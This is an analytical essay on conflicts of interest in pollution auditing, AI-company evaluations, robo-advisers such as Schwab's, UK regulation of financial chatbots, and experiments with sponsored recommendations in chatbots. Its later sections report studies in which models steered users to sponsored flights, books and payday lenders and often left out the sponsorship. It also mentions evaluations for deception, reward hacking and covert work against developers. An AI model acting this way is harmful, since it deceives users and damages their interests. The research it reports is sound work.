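Under the last rule, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. Average pay stayed at 45,000.

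Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants in the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The auditors had reported that soot and dust from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of these plants, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of them. The colleges found that 59% of the plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that narrow range. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

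In the reformed system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors in the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, and the reform removed about 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of soot and dust readings from plants in the reformed system in the band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 14%.

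Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare the same firms under both, much as in a paired test. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the reformed terms. Firms that were willing and able to report accurately did so much less often when the plant was paying, so the old system's problem was not simply that it attracted dishonest people.

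### Effects on emissions

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Plants in the reformed system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The fall in air pollution was small and could have been chance. One water measure, biochemical oxygen demand, shows how much a factory's waste depletes the oxygen in a river. At plants whose waste water got no further treatment, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations in this measure would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

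The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. An honest report gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was under 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times.

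The estimate of the fall in emissions is less certain than the one for honest reporting. It depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the old system, and it drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. They think those readings are genuine, since the plants had long records of violations. They tentatively put the reform's cost at around $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300.

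### Why the reform worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment does not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat readings. But a simple sum shows why they may need one another. An auditor who invents a clean report saves the cost of measuring, *m*, and keeps future fees, *F*, that an honest report might lose him. If a repeat reading exposes him with probability *p*, he loses *L*. Honesty pays when

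*pL* > *m* + *F*.

Random assignment brings *F* close to zero, since the plant can neither rehire nor dismiss the auditor. Repeat readings raise *p*, and good pay raises *L* because he has more to lose if the regulator strikes him off. Higher pay alone would achieve little, since with *p* near zero he could keep the money. If repeat readings were the only change, *F* would remain in place, so an auditor known to be lenient would still win business.

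The timing of the bonus offers some evidence that it had an effect. At the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay, reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the bonus alone was too small to explain honest work, because measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit and the gap between the best and worst pay was 17,500. Auditors presumably also feared losing future assignments.

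Credit ratings provide a parallel. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

In 2013 the Gujarat researchers knew of no market where anyone but the audited party hired the auditor. English local government is a partial exception. A non-profit company, Public Sector Audit Appointments, chooses the auditors for almost all councils and sets their fees. The auditors it appointed finished only 5 of 467 audits for 2022–23 by the deadline. A shortage of qualified staff and low fees were among the reasons. The problem with fees fits the researchers' view that independent appointment also needs a fee that covers the work.

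Assigning auditors at random each year would suit large companies less well than textile plants, because an auditor needs a long time to learn the books of a company such as a bank. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. In an alternative that is still only a proposal, the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen would have companies buy insurance against losses that false accounts cause their shareholders, and have the insurer hire the auditor. The insurer would then lose money on a lenient audit.

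### Who selects and pays the assessors of AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside researchers work inside their companies and publish what they found. Both companies acknowledge that this practice has no settled standards, Anthropic in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) and OpenAI in a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The early terms may therefore become the model for later ones.

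The developers choose their own assessors. According to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic has given employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must also approve each researcher Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

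The US government still lets AI companies choose their own auditors. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The published list of deadlines does not specify who should pay the auditors or what they may publish.

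*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic said when it announced the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. They also do other business together, and in December 2025 they announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train to use Claude in work for clients. Accenture began as the consulting arm of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The Sarbanes-Oxley rules address much the same combination of checking a company and doing business with it, and they bar American auditors from having close business relationships with the companies they audit.

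Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. This removes the fee but not all of *F*. Transluce hopes to follow its first assessment, which lasts six weeks, with a fuller one in early 2027 that has broader access, but the two sides have not yet settled the terms. An assessor whose reputation depends on seeing inside the leading companies may value the next invitation as much as an accountant values the next fee. Goodfire's independence can be questioned for a different reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI, which mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, looks like contract work.

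### Who may redact the reports

According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. In an early example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

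OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, do not let OpenAI demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both assessors may explain publicly how such limits affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the agreement.

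Readers of these reports are in much the same position as shareholders, who see the auditor's opinion but not the working papers. But PCAOB inspectors can read an accountant's working papers and fine the accountant for poor work. No outside body has that power over the assessors of AI companies, and nobody repeats a random fifth of their tests. The board committee that receives Transluce's full report is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it is still part of the organisation being assessed.

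### Whether honesty towards users is in scope

Transluce's work is the most relevant to honest advice. Transluce will review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. A test for deception might catch an assistant that lies to a saver about a fund's charges, but not necessarily one that recommends the worse of two respectable funds without saying anything false. Detecting that would take a statistical comparison of many answers.

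The other assessments have less to do with the advice that models give users. OpenAI's first round focuses on models during training and internal use, not on what they tell the public. The controls that the six companies promised the White House include monitoring to ensure that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Accenture's work for Anthropic includes "alignment assessments", a term broad enough to cover honesty towards users, but the announcement does not mention biased advice.

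Apollo is looking for signs that OpenAI's models covertly work against their developer's intentions. This tests loyalty to the developer. If a company deliberately trained its assistant to favour a fund manager who paid the company, the assistant could pass because it would be doing what its developer intended.

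## Automated financial advice, from robo-advisers to chatbots

An automated adviser can favour the company that runs it while working as its developer intended. In 2022 the SEC settled a case about an investment service that kept part of every client's money in cash, on which the company earned interest. People at the company had chosen the service's settings, so investigators could find out what they had chosen and why. Chatbots now answer many of the same questions, usually without a regulator's authorisation.

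### How a robo-adviser works

A robo-adviser is an online service that uses software to choose and manage a client's investments. The client answers a questionnaire about her age, income and goals, and how she would react if her savings fell by a fifth. The software turns her answers into a risk score, matches the score to a portfolio of low-fee funds and buys them. If a rising market then lifts shares from 60% of her portfolio to 66%, the software sells some shares and buys bonds to restore the balance.

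Many robo-advisers choose the mix with some version of a method that the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. In its simplest form, the software picks the fraction *w* to invest in shares that makes

*wm* − ½*λw*²*σ*²

as large as possible. Here *m* is the extra return it expects from shares over safe assets, *σ* measures how much that return varies, and *λ* is the client's dislike of risk, estimated from her answers. The best choice is *w* = *m*/(*λσ*²). If *m* is 4% and *σ* is 16%, a client with a *λ* of 2.5 gets about 63% in shares, and a client with a *λ* of 5 gets half as much.

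This formula does not include the firm's income. But the firm can add a condition, such as a minimum amount of cash or a preference for its own funds, and the software will find the best portfolio that meets it. Every client who gives the same answers then gets the same bias.

American law treats the firm behind the software as an investment adviser, because it earns money by advising people on securities. It therefore owes clients the same loyalty and care as a firm with human advisers, as SEC staff confirmed in 2017 guidance. *Investment Advisers’ Fiduciary Duties*, by Caiazza, Rosenblum and Sartain, explains that a firm using AI is responsible for every decision its program makes, so the duty of care requires it to test the program before launch and regularly afterwards. The firm also has to watch for conflicts between what the program infers and what the client has said, such as when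 an estimate of her appetite for risk based on her behaviour contradicts her stated wishes.

Under the duty of loyalty, the firm should tell clients how it uses the software, what risks this brings and when staff may override it. Caiazza and colleagues doubt that clients would benefit from highly technical detail. They are probably right, but a firm can often describe a conflict of interest in one sentence without explaining any code.

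Software can also spread an unintentional error to thousands of clients at once. In 2023 the robo-adviser Betterment agreed to pay $9 million over its automated tax-saving service, which had coding errors and did not always work as Betterment had described. The SEC found that more than 25,000 accounts had lost about $4 million in potential tax benefits. Few clients would have noticed the missing savings, but the code and trading records contained evidence of the errors.

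### Schwab's free portfolios

The brokerage Charles Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015. Its advertisements promised "no hidden fees" and no advisory fees (ThinkAdvisor, 2022). Most other robo-advisers charged for advice, according to a law firm's note on LexBlog. Schwab instead kept roughly 6% to 30% of each portfolio in cash and moved that cash to its own bank. The bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

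Suppose a client invested $50,000 and the software kept 10% of it in cash. If the bank paid her 0.1% on that $5,000 and lent it out at 2.5%, it earned $120 a year, or 0.24% of her investment. That is close to the 0.25% that some rivals charged openly. Her statement showed no deduction because the cost to her was forgone returns.

Schwab told clients in its regulatory filings that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash their portfolios held. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the firm's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would cause clients to earn less, even at the same level of risk. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said that Schwab had actually set the cash level by how much money it wanted to make.

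A client could not have worked this out from her returns. In 2022, for example, shares and bonds both fell by more than 10%, so a client holding extra cash would have done better than one without it.

### How the SEC made its case

The SEC compared what Schwab had told clients with what Schwab knew from its own analyses, so it did not have to decide how much cash any client should have held. Under the *Capital Gains* decision, it also did not need to prove bad intent or a loss.

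Three Schwab companies settled with the SEC in June 2022 without admitting or denying its findings, so no court tested the evidence. They paid about $186.5 million, all of it for investors, including almost $46 million in disgorgement (the return of wrongful gains), more than $5 million in interest and a $135 million civil penalty. They also agreed to have an independent consultant review their compliance policies. Charles Schwab said in a statement that the portfolios had performed strongly for their level of risk. Even if that is true, it does not rebut the charge, which concerned how Schwab had described the cash in the portfolios.

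The penalty made the settlement a stronger deterrent than the no-profit rule, which only takes back the gain. If a firm gains *G* from a hidden conflict, and a regulator who discovers it takes back *G* and adds a penalty *F*, the conflict does not pay when

*p*(*G* + *F*) > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of discovery. With *G* at $45.9 million and *F* at $135 million, *p* has to exceed about 25%. The bank may have earned more from the cash than Schwab had to return, in which case the threshold would be higher.

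Six days before the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action over the same portfolios. According to ThinkAdvisor, the plaintiffs accused Schwab of breaching its fiduciary duty by keeping too much of clients' money in cash. The dismissal does not show that the allocation was sound. But a fiduciary claim like this one invites argument over the right amount of cash, which experts can dispute for years, whereas the SEC could point to a misleading description. The SEC can also demand internal documents before it brings a case, while private clients usually can't until their suit survives a motion to dismiss.

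The SEC's approach worked partly because Schwab had analysed the effect of holding cash in its portfolios. A firm may be safer if it never compares its portfolios with portfolios that would earn it less, because it then has no such analysis to hand over. The settlement also did not forbid the conflict of interest, and Schwab continued to offer free portfolios with a large share in cash.

### A proposal to remove conflicts from software

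On 26 July 2023, the SEC voted three to two to propose a rule that would have addressed both weaknesses. It covered brokers and investment advisers that use technology to predict or guide what investors do, whether by recommending a portfolio or by sending notifications from a trading app. A firm would have had to

1. test the technology before using it, and periodically afterwards, to find out whether it took the firm's own interest into account,
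2. decide whether this placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests, and
3. if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

Firms would also have had to keep records of this work. Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough, because the SEC thought these systems interact with investors too often and in ways too complex for a written notice to protect them.

A simple recommendation program illustrates the difference between eliminating and neutralising a conflict. Suppose it gives each fund a score

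*S* = *q* + *kπ*,

where *q* is how well the fund suits the client, *π* is the firm's profit on it and *k* is the weight the program puts on profit. Fund A has a *q* of 7.0 and earns the firm nothing. Fund B has a *q* of 6.8 and a *π* of 1. If *k* is 0.5, the program recommends B, by 7.3 to 7.0. The firm could eliminate the conflict by setting *k* to zero. It could neutralise it by leaving profit in the formula and adding a counterweight that puts A first again. An inspector could check either remedy with a paired test, running the program with and without the profit term.

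Such a rule would have required Schwab to test whether its bank's income had influenced the cash level. If that influence had put Schwab's interest ahead of its clients', Schwab would have had to remove it, even if it had clearly explained the arrangement to them.

Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, the two commissioners who voted against the proposal, objected to its breadth, as did much of the industry. The proposal defined technology to include almost any formula or model that guides investment decisions, which could cover an ordinary spreadsheet. Firms would have had to examine and document harmless uses as well as harmful ones, and some might have given up useful tools to avoid the expense. Critics also feared that the rule would in practice ban models whose reasoning a firm could not trace. These objections were serious, although a narrower definition would have met many of them.

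Critics also complained that the SEC was abandoning disclosure, on which American securities law has relied since the 1930s. Given the experiments with coin jars and lotteries, this objection is weak where investors cannot tell how much a conflict has changed the advice. The critics' stronger argument was that Regulation Best Interest and the advisers' fiduciary duty already applied to software. The SEC did penalise Schwab under existing law, but for what the firm told clients, and the conflict remained.

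The proposal's legal basis weakened in June 2024, when a federal appeals court struck down separate SEC rules on private funds. The court held that one of the provisions behind those rules protected only retail customers. The SEC had relied on the same provision for the technology proposal, which also covered other investors.

The SEC planned a revised version but never issued it. On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, it announced that it was withdrawing the proposal and 13 others. The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025) states that it does not intend to issue final rules on any of them, and that any future action would begin with a new proposal.

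### Chatbots outside the regulatory perimeter

The Schwab case and the 2023 proposal both concerned firms that the SEC already regulated, but the companies behind general-purpose chatbots are often outside financial regulation. In Britain, a firm generally needs authorisation to recommend particular investments as a business, but not if it only explains how investments work. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit but thinks tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

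Suppose a saver uploads her pension statement to a chatbot and asks which of two funds to choose. A human adviser who answered her would need authorisation, would have to give suitable advice and could not take a commission from the fund. In the FCA's view, none of these rules applies to a general-purpose chatbot that recommends one of the funds. If the recommendation is bad, she cannot complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms.

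The solicitor Gareth Fatchett disputes the FCA's position in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), though he accepts that there are legal complications. Oddly, under the FCA's position, two tools could give the saver the same answer and only the one that called itself a financial adviser would need authorisation.

Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, examined the problem in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), written for the regulator's board and published on 6 July 2026. The review reports an online survey of 5,026 British bank customers in April. Among those who managed their money in some way, such as budgeting or investing, 16% used AI to help. The figure was 20% among people reviewing investments. About a fifth of those who used AI for their finances had uploaded personal data or documents, such as bank statements.

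Only 26% of all respondents agreed that tools such as ChatGPT provide reliable financial information or advice, while 36% disagreed. But 57% of those who already used AI in financial services agreed. Three-quarters of AI users trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading them. Users can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they often cannot tell whether it is misleading.

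The survey also asked what would happen if financial advice from a general-purpose AI service went wrong. Only 40% of respondents knew that they would have no formal recourse. The rest either did not know or believed that some protection existed.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months. The review would examine how people use these models for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. Lawyers would consider when a conversation becomes advice, and whether a company that offers a general-purpose chatbot is giving financial advice "by way of business". Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) point out in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* that Mills did not recommend extending the perimeter now. After the review, the FCA could change its guidance,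 ask the government to move the perimeter or leave things as they are.

Part of the urgency comes from how chatbots may earn money. Mills warns that referral arrangements and paid placement could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapt. He suggests that the FCA seek stronger powers under the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury regulate a particular activity without requiring the firms involved to be fully authorised. The FCA might use such powers to ban AI companies from taking payment for recommending a pension, for example.

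Existing firms have an interest in stricter rules for their new competitors. PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the perimeter recommendation partly because it could help maintain a level playing field, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. The concern about unequal rules is still fair, because a bank offering targeted support needs permission to suggest a fund to a group of similar customers, while a chatbot can respond to one person's salary, debts and plans without permission.

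### The FCA's response

In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said that the regulator was building six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work. On Mills's timetable, the FCA would complete its review of general-purpose models by early January 2027, but it is unclear whether the review has begun. Also in October 2026, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). This makes an early change to the perimeter less likely, though the FCA could still revise its guidance.

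For now, the FCA has asked providers of general-purpose AI to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice, without setting a deadline. It has also published examples of how financial firms can test AI systems and assign responsibility for them, but these add no new requirements.

Disclaimers could correct the common but mistaken belief that AI-generated financial information is regulated. The FCA surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering buying some. EconoTimes reports that about 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and that 44% of the younger respondents held this belief. A disclaimer might lead some of them to seek a second opinion.

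A disclaimer does not show a saver whether a fund manager has paid for the recommendation, and it gives the provider no reason to improve the answer. It may even help the provider avoid regulation while the provider keeps encouraging people to ask about their pensions. Similar wording might help an American insurance agent in the same way under the five-part test.

Mills also proposed a free, public-interest AI service for financial information and guidance. It would avoid the conflict of interest in banks' targeted support if product sellers did not fund it.

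### Care and loyalty in a language model

Even if the law made a chatbot's provider a fiduciary, its duties would be harder to apply than a robo-adviser's. Andrew Lo, a finance professor at MIT, and Jillian Ross, a researcher at MIT's computer science laboratory, compare the two kinds of system in *My Co-Pilot, My Friend*. The paper's abstract, given in Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026), considers how the systems differ in meeting obligations of care and loyalty.

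A robo-adviser gives every client the same questionnaire. If it leaves out credit-card debt, the program will tell clients with such debt to invest money they should use to pay it off. A chatbot can ask about the debt and adapt its advice to an unusual situation, but it may fail to ask, make up a fact or change its answer when the client rewords the question. A court deciding whether advice was given with enough care could examine a robo-adviser's questionnaire and rules once for all its clients, while a chatbot may follow a different process in each conversation.

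Robo-advisers and chatbots differ in loyalty partly because chatbots are easier to persuade. If a client wants to put all her savings into one company's shares, a typical robo-adviser has no such portfolio to offer her. A sycophantic chatbot might agree that this is a good idea, even when no third party pays to bias its advice.

Lo and Ross propose a research agenda for putting fiduciary standards into practice, including "compliance modules" and rules that developers and regulators design together. A module might check each draft answer and, for example, block any investment recommendation until the model has asked about debts. This would suit the parts of the duty of care that a firm can write down as rules. It would be less useful against disloyalty, because a model that always picks a sponsor's fund from several acceptable ones could pass every check.

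Investigators would also find it harder to bring a case like Schwab over a chatbot. A minimum cash level is a number that someone typed into a program. If a developer trained a model to prefer a sponsor's fund, that preference would be spread across billions of numbers. A regulator could still demand the sponsor's contract, the model's written instructions and the staff's emails. But a bank that offers another company's model to its customers may have only the instructions, and its files would not reveal a preference that the developer had trained into the model.

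## Paid recommendations in AI chatbots

Written instructions can be enough to make a model favour a sponsor, without any retraining. In experiments published in 2026, a mild instruction led most models to recommend a sponsor's flight that cost about twice as much, and chatbots instructed to promote certain books led most readers to choose one of them. AI companies have begun to sell advertising in their chatbots, though OpenAI promises to keep it out of the answers.

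### Advertising in ChatGPT

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, showing them to adults in the United States on the free plan or the low-cost Go plan. More expensive plans have no ads, and free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI's *Test af annoncer i ChatGPT* (2026), the Danish edition of the announcement, also describes plans to extend the test to other countries. The company added Canada, Australia and New Zealand to the list in March, and Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea in May.

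Google started earlier, bringing ads to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites reports that ChatGPT's ads were earning about $100 million a year within six weeks of their launch.

OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's responses to earlier ads. It labels ads as sponsored and places them below the response, according to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks. OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive or regulated topics and gives health, mental health and politics as examples. It does not mention finance, so it is unclear whether a saver who asks about a pension could see an ad for a fund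 below the answer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports. Anthropic went further in February 2026, saying that Claude would carry no ads.

Both promises resemble a commission ban that a firm imposes on itself and can lift. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) points out that companies now testing ads in chatbots had earlier called them "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Users also cannot check OpenAI's promise for themselves, because they never see the answer they would have got if nobody had advertised.

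### Advertisements beside an answer and inside it

Suppose a saver asks a chatbot which of two pension funds is better, and one fund's manager is an advertiser. She can ignore his ad if it appears below an answer that would have been the same without it. But if his payment changes which fund the chatbot recommends, or how favorably it describes each one, she has no separate ad to ignore.

Working advertising into a chatbot's answers would barely change its scores on ordinary tests of ability. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an early study of the practice, found that it lowered scores by about 2% on certain benchmarks.

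In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied ads that leave the rest of the answer unchanged. For each of 258 conversations, they placed the same ad before, early in, late in or after the same answer, with and without a sponsored label, and asked people to compare the versions. People tended to dislike the positions where the ad was easiest to notice, and a label shifted their preference towards the end of the answer. OpenAI's format therefore seems to suit readers. It suits advertisers less well because they pay to be noticed, which gives them a reason to ask for ads that are less separate from the answer.

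A chatbot maker's promise about its own ads may also not cover payments to other firms. AI agents fetch information through outside tools, such as a product search, and whoever runs the tool can put paid items in the results. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (*Ads for Agents*, November 2026) found evidence of advertising on only 579 of 101,363 openly accessible tool servers. But 9.3% of the ads they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and about two-thirds of the links hid their destination.

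Many of the ads were affiliate links, which earn a tool's operator a commission on products it might have listed anyway. Even when a tool labels an ad, the user learns of it only if the model repeats the label in its answer. Pouryousef and colleagues propose attaching a standard note to each paid item, so that the user's app could display the note regardless of what the model wrote.

### Readers and a persuasive chatbot

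Salvi and colleagues measured how far a chatbot can change what people choose. They recruited 2,012 regular readers of e-books in the United States and had each of them pick one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book. (The researchers later found that they could not deliver the books and paid out the price instead.)

The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the five conditions, the sponsored books came first, either in the search results or in the chatbot's list, and the chatbot described all books neutrally. In the other three, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose a sponsored book. One of these three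 groups got no warning. Another learned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and saw a "Sponsored" label beside them. For the last group, the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
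| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuasion with warning and label | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuasion with concealment | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Replacing the search page with a chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade them. Results did not differ significantly between the five models.

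The researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection score is the share of named books that were sponsored, or zero for participants who noticed no bias. When the system used persuasion without a label, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but the books they named were usually sponsored (80.1%).

The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about its rivals, praised it, and related it to what the reader had said she liked. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot had played down the alternatives, though that is only a correlation. The chatbots seldom made things up, so a regulator who checked their answers for false statements would have missed nearly all of this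 promotion.

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. Participants chose again after the researchers revealed the study's purpose and named the sponsored books. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it, but hardly changed in the search group.

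Salvi and colleagues conclude from the similar keep rates that the chatbots had really convinced participants. That reading is generous, because about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost around $7. Most of them cannot have cared much about any of the books, so comparing keep rates would probably miss a modest loss.

### How far the label result reaches

The warning and label lowered the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors of the two groups were 2.4 and 2.5 points, which gives a rough 95% range for the effect of

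−5.7 ± 1.96 × √(2.4² + 2.5²) = −5.7 ± 6.8.

The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of 12.5 points to a rise of about one, so the experiment does not show that labels are useless. But even a fall of 12.5 points would have left nearly half of the readers choosing a sponsored book, more than twice the rate expected by chance. The comparison is also slightly weaker than one within a single experiment, because the group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with labels in February.

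The detection score of 35.1% is based on a question about bias, so it does not show that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels. Someone who had seen them might have thought the chatbot was being open, answered no and scored zero. Salvi and colleagues suspect that readers noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. In some conversations, the chatbot presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality, much as blog readers had taken a disclosed conflict of interest for a sign of expertise. Otherwise the label barely changed the chatbots' tactics, whereas the human advisers in the coin-jar experiment exaggerated more once clients knew of their conflict.

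Salvi and colleagues' result counts against a policy of letting companies sell influence over the answer itself as long as they label it. They did not test what OpenAI sells, which is a labelled ad beneath an independent answer. They also did not add labels to the condition where sponsored books merely came first, but a label had little to correct there because only 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book.

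The software picked the sponsored books at random, so on average they were no worse than the others on the screen. A reader who saw the label and still took the chatbot's suggestion risked very little, and she might be more careful when choosing a pension. In a real market, the firm that can pay most for a recommendation may be the one with the highest margin, as with the expensive annuities that American brokers sold, and the same persuasion would then cost customers a good deal of money. A real advertiser could also aim its pitch at the people most likely to want the product. But the experiment lasted a single session, and people who use a sponsored chatbot for months may learn to distrust it.

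### Models with instructions to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models recommend when the sponsored product is clearly worse value, but not what people then buy. A model played the assistant on a flight-booking site. Its instructions asked it to give priority to certain airlines, which the researchers chose at random for each trial, but did not order it to recommend them. When a customer asked for help, the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700.

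Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Customers who appeared well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who appeared poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor, and GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices, times or stops, but when the models mentioned a sponsored flight, they left out the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the least likely to recommend the more expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored one, it left out the sponsorship 98% of the time. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator, has treated rankings as deceptive when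 they look objective but secretly depend on payment. The booking site will have to display the sponsorship label itself if customers are to see it reliably.

*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions, and that the cheapest flight is not always the best. A richer traveller may well pay more for a better airline. But Wu and colleagues chose the sponsors at random, so a preference for better airlines would not favour the sponsored ones.

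The point about instructions is partly fair, because the study gives no evidence that any chatbot on the market steers its users this way. It applies less well to another test, in which someone in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The instructions named several payday lenders, which make short, very expensive loans, and told the model to promote them when this was necessary for the user's benefit. A model could therefore have followed the instructions without recommending any of them. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never recommended one, while the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time.

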